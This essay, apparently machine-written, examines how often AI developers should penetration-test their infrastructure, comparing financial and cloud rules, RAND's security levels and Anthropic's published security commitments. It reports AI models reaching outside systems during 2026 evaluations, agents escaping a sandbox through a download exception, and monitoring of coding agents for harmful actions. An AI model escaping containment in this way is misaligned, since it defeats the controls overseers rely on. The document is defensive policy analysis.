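The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires all but the smallest financial firms to test the systems behind their critical or important functions every year. Suitable methods include penetration tests, scans, code reviews and questionnaires, so a firm may not have to run a penetration test every year.

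The deeper kind is threat-led penetration testing, the form of attacker emulation defined in the EU regulation discussed earlier. Firms selected by regulators normally undergo it at least every three years, though a regulator can change a particular firm's interval. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and ends with a purple-team exercise.

One reason to combine a yearly ordinary test with a deep test every third year is that this takes less labor than a deep test every year. Suppose an ordinary test takes two people two weeks (four person-weeks) and a deep test takes four people 12 weeks (48 person-weeks). The combination averages 20 person-weeks a year, compared with 48 for a yearly deep test. Few people have the skills to run deep tests, and long attacks on live systems risk disrupting payments. A firm also needs time to repair what the testers find before it can learn much from another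 deep test.

The ordinary tests catch common mistakes soon after they appear. The deep test looks for attacks that take weeks to work out and checks whether the defenders notice them. This combination works well if difficult flaws appear slowly, as they may in a bank's payment system that changes little from year to year.

DORA's three-year interval between deep tests is long for a system that serves AI models. In the interval model from earlier, a flaw that only the deep test can find, and that each test has a 50 per cent chance of finding, would remain undiscovered for an average of 4.5 years. By then the company might have replaced the AI model, the serving software and the accelerators. An AI company could sensibly copy DORA's two kinds of test, but it would need to run the deep one more often or require it whenever a new serving system is introduced.

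DORA can also affect AI companies through their customers. If a bank relies on a model for a critical function, its contract must require the supplier to cooperate in the bank's threat-led test. Where separate tests could disrupt the supplier's other customers, several banks can run a joint test. The testers would look for ways to harm the banks, such as stopping the service or reading their prompts, so they might not test whether someone could copy the model's weights without interrupting the service.

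### Government cloud rules

CA-8 leaves the frequency of testing open, and FedRAMP sets it to at least once a year. FedRAMP's guidance for testers includes attacks from one customer's account on another customer and on the provider's management systems. PCI DSS has a similar requirement for some providers, which Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies* describes as using penetration tests to confirm that the controls separating customers' environments work.

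Both are useful to an AI company that rents its accelerators, since the provider's rules usually forbid it to run such attacks itself. The company can ask the provider for the test results and check whether they covered the type of machine it rents. A provider may have thoroughly tested the separation between ordinary virtual machines without testing the high-speed links between accelerators.

### Laws and standards written for AI

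Rules written for AI are more likely to mention model theft, but they don't set a fixed interval for penetration tests.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring penetration tests. It obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice describes one way to comply. A company that signs it must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also calls for outside security reviews and red-teaming of networks and buildings, but doesn't specify how often. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act another way.

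Under EN 304 223, the baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, developers should test models and systems before release, preferably with independent testers who have relevant skills. They should treat a major update as a new version and test it again. They should also check whether users could work out non-public parts of a model from its outputs. This is the closest any of these texts comes to requiring an extraction test, though a developer could probably comply without simulating an attack through fake accounts. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law refers to it.

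In the United States, NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. It is also writing overlays that adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular uses of AI. These documents can help a company choose its controls, but they don't create a legal duty to hire penetration testers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish policies explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. The weights of a model that customers can use only through an API count as unreleased, because the company hasn't published them. The law doesn't require a penetration test or a security audit.

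The law does require companies to follow the policies they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. This may encourage companies to promise "regular" testing, which they can't easily fail to do, instead of an annual outside penetration test, which would hold them to a deadline.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published policies. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department's Part 500 rules once gave companies a choice but now require an annual penetration test. The new office doesn't have to require the same of AI companies, but its colleagues in the department will have several years' experience enforcing a testing rule.

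### RAND's tests at each security level

RAND's 2024 report gives more detail on what testers should do than any of these laws does, but its benchmarks have no legal force. Each benchmark level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Testing measures | Stated interval |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | The company's own security team looks for flaws | At least once a year |
| SL2 | An accredited outside organisation reviews the system and runs a penetration test; the company offers a bug bounty and sends its staff practice phishing emails | Before the company considers the system secure |
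| SL3 | The security team runs penetration tests, which include the buildings; an elite outside team attacks with the design, the code and employees' credentials | Continuous for the security team, none for the outside team |
| SL4 | Software and people try to get the weights out; testers look for new attacks on the systems that give access to them | Continuous for the software, none for the people |
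| SL5 | A dedicated team searches for unknown flaws | None |

The yearly review at SL1 is the only test with a stated frequency. Read literally, SL2 would let a company pass one outside test and never run another. RAND probably doesn't intend this, because SL2 also requires staff to keep searching for vulnerabilities specific to their system. RAND is more exact about software updates, requiring production systems to install security updates within 21 days at SL2 and critical ones within seven days at SL3.

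At SL3, the outside team can request any access or information that would let it test another part of the system. Its members would often have worked for groups such as Google's Project Zero, which finds unknown flaws in widely used software. RAND wants them to pay special attention to the software staff use to work with the weights and to how it verifies staff identities.

SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should protect the weights even if an attacker has completely defeated the other. Testers have to attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. This is much stricter than an ordinary penetration test, in which testers who got past the first layer but not the second would usually report that the weights were safe. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. If a team needed two weeks per layer, a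 full test would take four weeks at SL3 and 16 at SL5.

The automated attempts at SL4 use a program placed inside the protected area with the weights. It repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet, so the company soon learns if someone has opened a connection by mistake. The program tries only the routes its developers thought of. For the manual attempts, a team starts on the server that holds the weights and looks for more inventive ways out.

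Testers at SL4 also need to check the limit on outgoing data. RAND suggests that all connections out of a protected area should together carry no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights in a year. For a one-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes, so a thief with a copy compressed 16-fold would need 15 months to get it out. For limits at SL3, RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. Making the same assumption at SL4 would reduce the allowance to 5 gigabytes a year and lengthen the theft to more than 12 years.

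A company may have several protected areas, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit on outgoing data, so testers should add up how much can leave all of them. They should also check that the limits work under real customer use, because the value in the security plan means little if engineers have to raise it every time a product becomes popular. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about this kind of limit. Some called it extremely useful, while others said it would be ineffective and seriously harm legitimate use.

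At SL5, the team looks for unreported flaws, especially in software that protects the weights. This work is closer to research than to a scheduled test. If the team finds nothing in a year, the software might be sound or the team might have missed something, and a deadline wouldn't help show which.

In the essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has since called for tests of this difficulty every quarter. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems using unknown flaws, physical break-ins and deception of staff. The essay gives no evidence that quarterly tests are better than yearly ones. If each exercise lasted the 12 weeks that DORA requires, four would take 48 weeks a year, so the agencies would have to run much shorter attacks or test almost continuously.

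### The SL5 draft standard

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns part of RAND's highest security level into detailed controls. It follows the structure of NIST's SP 800-53 and covers ten of its control families, from access control to system integrity. It omits the assessment, authorisation and monitoring family, which contains CA-8, the control for penetration testing. A company that followed only this draft would build shielded rooms and isolated networks but would have no general requirement to penetration-test them.

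SL5 may still require penetration tests, even though the draft omits them. The draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and custom hardware, and it says that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Later versions will build on several of these standards, including FedRAMP's strictest set. If they keep FedRAMP's testing controls, they will require a penetration test at least once a year.

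Elsewhere in the draft, one control requires tests of whether model weights can be exfiltrated, but lets each company decide how often to run them. Another requires developers to test their systems and also leaves the frequency blank. Companies using the draft now would therefore have no deadline for exfiltration tests, although they would have to rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months, depending on their access.

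Its most specific tests are for accelerators. Before accepting a delivery, a company tests a sample to confirm that the host machine can't read protected memory, that the chip can prove its identity and state, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. These checks cover the lowest layer of a serving system, which ordinary penetration tests often miss. But they happen before installation, so they can't reveal mistakes engineers make when setting up the cluster.

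The draft's isolation rules would also complicate testing. Only software that has passed its own tests and carries a valid signature may run in the areas that hold the weights. This would include penetration testers' tools, such as the program that RAND wants running continuously at SL4. The company would have to either sign a program designed to send data out, which would put a dangerous tool inside the most sensitive network, or test on a copy of the protected area where the rule doesn't apply, which may miss faults in the real one.

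Who approves the result is also unresolved. The draft lets a company's own chief security officer certify its buildings, but lists the value of such self-certification as an open question. RAND, by contrast, calls for outside testers at SL2 and above.

### Deadlines and box-ticking

Critics of fixed intervals say they reward companies for testing on time rather than for learning anything. An assessor can easily check that a test took place in the past 12 months, but needs much more time and skill to judge whether the test was any good. Part 500 sets no minimum length for its annual test, so a firm could hire the cheapest qualified tester for a few days, or choose the one who found the fewest problems last year, and still meet the deadline.

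PCI DSS has a customised option for companies that can justify their own approach. According to WithPCI, these companies must test "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks and threats". This better describes what a testing programme should achieve, but it is much harder to enforce, because a company that hasn't tested for two years can argue that it didn't need to.

The main reply to critics of mandatory testing is that managers will tend to postpone penetration tests if they can, because the tests cost money and delay other work, while their benefits are hard to see. Nevo argues more generally that AI companies bear only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with a model, and that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may fall behind. A legal minimum applies to all of them, so none gains by skipping the test.

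New York's experience gives this reply some support. The department replaced its flexible rule with a fixed one, which suggests that it no longer thought monitoring was an adequate substitute for testing. But the change doesn't show how many firms had been skipping tests, or whether annual tests have prevented any break-ins.

The same amendment moved in the opposite direction on audits. According to JD Supra, the department had proposed annual independent audits for the largest firms, but the final version lets them set the frequency based on risk. The department noted that many of these firms already carried out more than one audit a year. An annual minimum would have changed practice only at firms that audited less than once a year, which is the purpose of a minimum.

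An audit is also a weaker safeguard than a penetration test. An auditor might confirm that a manager signed the company's rule requiring keys on every SGLang server, while a tester would try to connect to the servers without a key.

Much of the objection applies to rules that set a date and little else. PCI DSS partly avoids it by also requiring minimum test contents, independent testers, retests, and new tests after significant changes. A minimum frequency also allows unpredictable dates, since a company that must test at least every 12 months can pick a random day between the sixth and twelfth month after its last test.

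PCI DSS requires companies to keep the results of tests and repairs for at least 12 months, according to Cloudaware. A company that tests annually could delete last year's report at about the time the new one arrives, and an assessor would never see that both described the same unsecured server. A rule for AI companies could easily fix this by requiring them to keep reports for three or four years. This would cost almost nothing and make it much easier to spot a company that tests on time but doesn't fix what it finds.

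## What AI developers say about their own testing

None of the rules in the previous section requires an AI company to publish its penetration test results, so customers and the public learn mostly what the company chooses to tell them. Anthropic is a useful case because it publishes a safety policy, a list of security goals and, every few months, a long risk report. These documents name weight theft as a threat and describe many defences against it, but they give much less information about how often anyone tests those defences by attacking them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI may test more or less, so their practices can't be inferred from Anthropic's.

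### Anthropic's tests and their intervals

In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to work with a range of outside red teams and penetration testers and to simulate sophisticated attacks, including insider threats and compromised software suppliers. It also planned to have testers try to breach its buildings and to plant fake model weights as decoys. A programme like this would reach many of the systems that a test of the public API misses. But Anthropic called the plans non-binding and did not say how often it would test.

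The company does give intervals for other kinds of checking, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and elsewhere:

| Activity | Stated interval | Who does it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and penetration tests (2024 plan) | None | Outside experts | Infrastructure, including insider and supplier attacks |
| Sandbox checks | Before every cyber evaluation | Whoever runs the evaluation, with help from the model | Whether the model can get out |
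| Risk Report | Every three to six months | Anthropic's staff, sometimes with outside reviewers | Catastrophic risks and the measures against them |
| Procedural review | About once a year | An outside organisation | Whether Anthropic followed its own policy |

According to the policy, the yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it is not a penetration test. The reviewer might confirm that the last Risk Report came out on time without anyone having tried to break into the model registry.

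The sandbox checks have the strictest timing. Anthropic introduced them after its models reached outside systems during evaluations in 2026. It asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox's isolation before each evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also asks them to let the model look for a way out, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Tying the checks to each evaluation is sensible, and would catch a setting that someone changed the week before.

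But the checks are designed to keep a model in, so they may miss ways for a thief to get in from outside. A sandbox with no route to the internet might still accept commands from every machine on the private network, like the SGLang servers in the earlier example. Anthropic also uses its own models to probe the sandboxes that hold its training and evaluation work. It says these sandboxes are typically isolated from its production systems, so the results may not apply to the servers that handle customer requests.

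The word "red-teaming" causes confusion here too. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming". It had built an automated system and compared it with participants in bug bounties between April and September. The targets were filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system matched the best human submission once and beat it 23 times. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

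The result is impressive, though the 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions and Anthropic judged the outcome itself. The result has no bearing on weight theft. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's goals, the bounty rewards people who find jailbreaks, so its hundreds of participants weren't looking for a way into the servers.

Anthropic also discusses model extraction by query separately from attacks on its infrastructure. The weight security appendix of its February 2026 Risk Report sorts attacks into six categories: compromised staff devices, supply chains, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining more access than an account should have) and data exfiltration. All six target Anthropic's systems or the people and suppliers around them. Anthropic's reports on distillation campaigns cover extraction by query, but they describe real attacks by competitors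 rather than tests.

### Hardening work and its targets

Anthropic began a company-wide effort in April 2026 to strengthen its defences, after deciding that its exposure was growing faster than its protection. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs, and most had done so by early summer.

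Several of the changes would have interrupted the theft in the earlier example. Anthropic's internal services must now verify each other's identity before communicating, so a build machine couldn't simply send commands to an inference server. The computing clusters block all outgoing traffic by default. Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain weights.

A penetration test would show whether these changes work. The phrase "by default" implies exceptions, and OpenAI's agents escaped through an exception for software downloads. The serving system also needs at least one way to send answers to customers. Testers would want a list of every permitted connection and would then try to send a dummy file through each one.

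Anthropic's next large security goal, due on 1 July 2027, is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements. In the same passage, the company says that security depends on the weakest link. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the list had 50 items and the company finished 45, a thief would need only one of the remaining five. The target probably reflects what a large company can realistically finish in a year, but testers would still have to find out whether any unfinished item lies on a path to the weights.

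In October, Anthropic added data-centre physical security and platform security to this goal because it is building its own data centres and running more of its work directly on physical machines. This should also let it test more, since it can send testers to its own racks to attack the links between accelerators.

### Attackers left out of the claim

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. This standard differs from RAND's similarly named SL3 in which attackers it is meant to stop.

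In the February Risk Report, Anthropic says that ASL-3 should protect weights against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. This claim excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic applies the last term to anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, so it could include an engineer with no hacking skill.

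A system that meets RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) should withstand a disgruntled employee. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not require this if the employee can request access to the machines that hold the model weights. The gap grew in May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy. Before then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

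Some of the ten controls Anthropic lists make a theft by an employee harder, including a rule that a second employee must approve access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. But Anthropic doesn't claim that the controls would be enough to prevent one. It wrote in February that defending against sophisticated insiders and states requires investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

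Testers should cover at least the attackers a developer claims to defend against. A team that starts with an engineer's access and copies the weights hasn't disproved the ASL-3 claim, which excludes that kind of attacker, but the company would badly want to know. The test report should list such results separately, so that they are neither left out of the summary nor mistaken for a failure to meet the claim.

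Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Editions before version 3 listed the controls that each level required. Version 3, from February 2026, drops the lists for future levels as "overly rigid" and asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. An assessor can check a list of controls without attacking anything, but an argument that thieves are unlikely to succeed needs evidence, and a failed attempt by skilled testers is some of the most direct evidence available. However, the company writes the argument and can choose which tests to mention.

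For the most dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but says it can't commit to this on its own. "Roughly" is as loose as Google DeepMind's "generally aligned", so a company could meet the aim without adopting RAND's measure of continuously trying to extract the weights.

### Estimates of the level reached

The best-known outside estimate is from a talk in May 2025. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were still much lower. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, and is the first author of the SL5 draft standard discussed earlier.

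She called this her own estimate and said that nobody had stated the levels publicly. Her work gives her unusually good contact with the companies, though that is not the same as auditing them, and she didn't say which company was at which level. She also wants companies and governments to spend far more on security, which gives her some reason to stress how much it still needs to improve.

Thiergart said in the talk that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 benchmark allows weights only on servers, so any company that permitted this hadn't fully met SL2. This supports the low end of her estimate.

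The estimate is well over a year old, and the companies have had time to improve. The commentary *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, also without an audit. Anthropic's February 2026 statement is narrower but more reliable, because a company has little reason to understate its security. Anthropic excluded states and insiders with access from its claim, effectively saying that it had not reached SL4. It also did not claim to meet all of SL3.

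Anthropic also appears to be working on much higher levels of security. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much such isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. It had paid less attention to the physical security these environments would need. It had also built a prototype, running on live traffic, that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. The accompanying signatures on internal traffic have so far caught one harmless fault.

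These projects show what Anthropic is working towards. RAND's levels describe a system, so it makes more sense to rate the registry or the inference cluster than the whole company. A single number for the company would obscure differences between systems, since an advanced prototype can exist alongside a contractor's system that nobody has checked.

### Embedded evaluators and outside reviewers

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company. It says they will get deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually have. It set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support such access, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

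The description doesn't mention infrastructure testing. "Internal information" could include penetration test reports, and an evaluator who reads those could judge whether the scope was reasonable and whether the problems were fixed. But someone hired to study a model's behaviour may never ask for them. The arrangement could easily be extended to give the evaluator the right to read every test report in full and to watch at least one exercise a year. Specialists would still need to carry out the attacks on live servers.

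The outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports have a similar limit. The reviewer gets a nearly unredacted report and publishes an opinion, usually within 30 days. Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience evaluating dangerous capabilities and tendencies in models, but not experience in network penetration testing. In that time, a reviewer can spot a weak argument about weight security but can't find out whether the build system has a route to the registry.

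Anthropic must commission such a review only when a report both covers a model capable of dramatically speeding up AI research and has significant redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request one. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the Trust had not done so for the August report and thinks it should next time.

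### Secrecy and disclosure

The case for keeping findings secret is that attackers could use them. If a report said "The inference servers accept commands without a key from the build network," a thief could exploit the flaw until someone fixed it, and even afterwards would have an idea of where to look for similar mistakes. Anthropic reserves the right to redact information that others could exploit to cause harm, along with trade secrets, private data and anything the law requires it to withhold.

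Redacting the public versions of security documents mostly hinders attackers who can't take over an employee's account, and probably doesn't hinder a state. Anthropic gives the unredacted version of its security goals to all full-time employees, and its full Risk Reports to staff with ordinary clearance, so an attacker who takes over one employee's account might be able to read them. Sharing these documents widely lets employees object if the public version is misleading, but detailed test findings should go to far fewer people.

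The argument for disclosure is that outsiders can't otherwise tell a well-tested company from a badly tested one. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers might find the same sentence about regular penetration testing on both websites. The supplier that tests more thoroughly may then have higher costs but no advantage in winning the contract.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, says that the earliest of the 2026 evaluation incidents went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have detected the problem. These incidents happened in another organisation's environment, so the three months don't measure how well Anthropic monitors its own servers. They do show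 how long a real incident took to detect, which the public knows only because something went wrong.

The August Risk Report contained another case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 to April 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier. This was a failure of safeguards, not a break-in, but a penetration test with a narrow scope makes the same kind of mistake. Both cases arose at the edge of the company, with an evaluator or a contractor. If a company published the categories of system it tests, outsiders might ask why contractors weren't included.

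Anthropic published the second case itself, and in a later account of the evaluation incidents it admitted that its checks before release had failed to warn it of misbehaviour this severe. Zvi credits the company with revealing a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, provided it isn't "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of a voluntary report can't check. A company that describes its failures also gets critical headlines and letters from Congress, which it might have avoided by saying nothing. A common reporting format for every developer would remove much of that disadvantage.

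Some information should go only to other defenders. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked trusted systems for sharing incident reports, threat intelligence and security lessons second in importance among all their proposals, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. If one company's testers find a way to take weights from SGLang, every other company that uses SGLang needs to hear about it before the public does. Confidential sharing wouldn't help the bank choose a supplier, though, so it can't replace publication.

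Anthropic already publishes some performance figures, as distinct from findings. Its February Risk Report describes a model that monitors the coding agents its staff use for harmful actions. Anthropic found that the model caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated attacks, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 86 to 94 per cent. The company also wrote that employees' own checks of the agents' commands appear weak "against even simple attempts" to make a command look relevant. It evidently judged that it could publish a detection rate and a known weakness without revealing too much. The appendix on weight security has no equivalent figure for human intruders.

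### What a company could safely publish

A short yearly statement would be enough to tell serious testing from a token effort. For the company in the earlier example, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Longest gap between expert tests | 7 months |
| Kinds of system tested | 6 of 7 |
| Tester-days | 60, of which outsiders worked 40 |
| Attacker imitated | OC3, starting from a developer's account |
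| Serious findings repaired by the deadline | 9 of 12; the other 3 repaired since |

A developer's statement about its testing should give the longest gap between tests rather than use a phrase such as "tested annually". A company that tests in January of one year and December of the next has tested in both years, but 23 months apart. The statement should cover only past tests, because disclosing the date of the next one would help an intruder.

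Tester-days show the depth of the work. Two people working for two weeks make 20 tester-days, and four people working for 12 weeks make 240, yet a company could describe either as its annual penetration test. Days worked by AI agents should be counted separately, because they cost so little that including them would soon make the total meaningless.

The kinds of system should come from a list that all developers share, such as the seven rows in the earlier comparison of a narrow test with a wider one. Otherwise each company will define the list to include only what it has tested. Naming an untested system publicly could guide attackers to it, so the public statement can give just the count, and the company can give large customers the details in confidence. Outsiders can guess some gaps anyway. If they know that a company rents its accelerators, they can guess that it hasn't attacked the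 provider's equipment.

The share of serious findings repaired needs the most care. A company could improve this figure by choosing not to fix a flaw and dropping it from the total, so the total has to include every serious finding. Small numbers can also help attackers, who could infer from "two of three repaired" that one flaw is still open. The company could withhold the figure until it has blocked the last route an attacker could use, but after a limit of, say, six months, it would have to explain the delay to an outside reviewer.

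The number of findings shouldn't be used to score a company. A company with forty findings may be careless, or it may have an excellent team of testers. A company that expects criticism for a high count will hire testers who find fewer problems.

Someone also has to check the statement. The outside organisation that reviews Anthropic's procedures each year could compare the statement's dates and tester-days with contracts and invoices, without seeing the findings. Checking the repairs would require someone who can read the test reports and judge whether the problems were really fixed.
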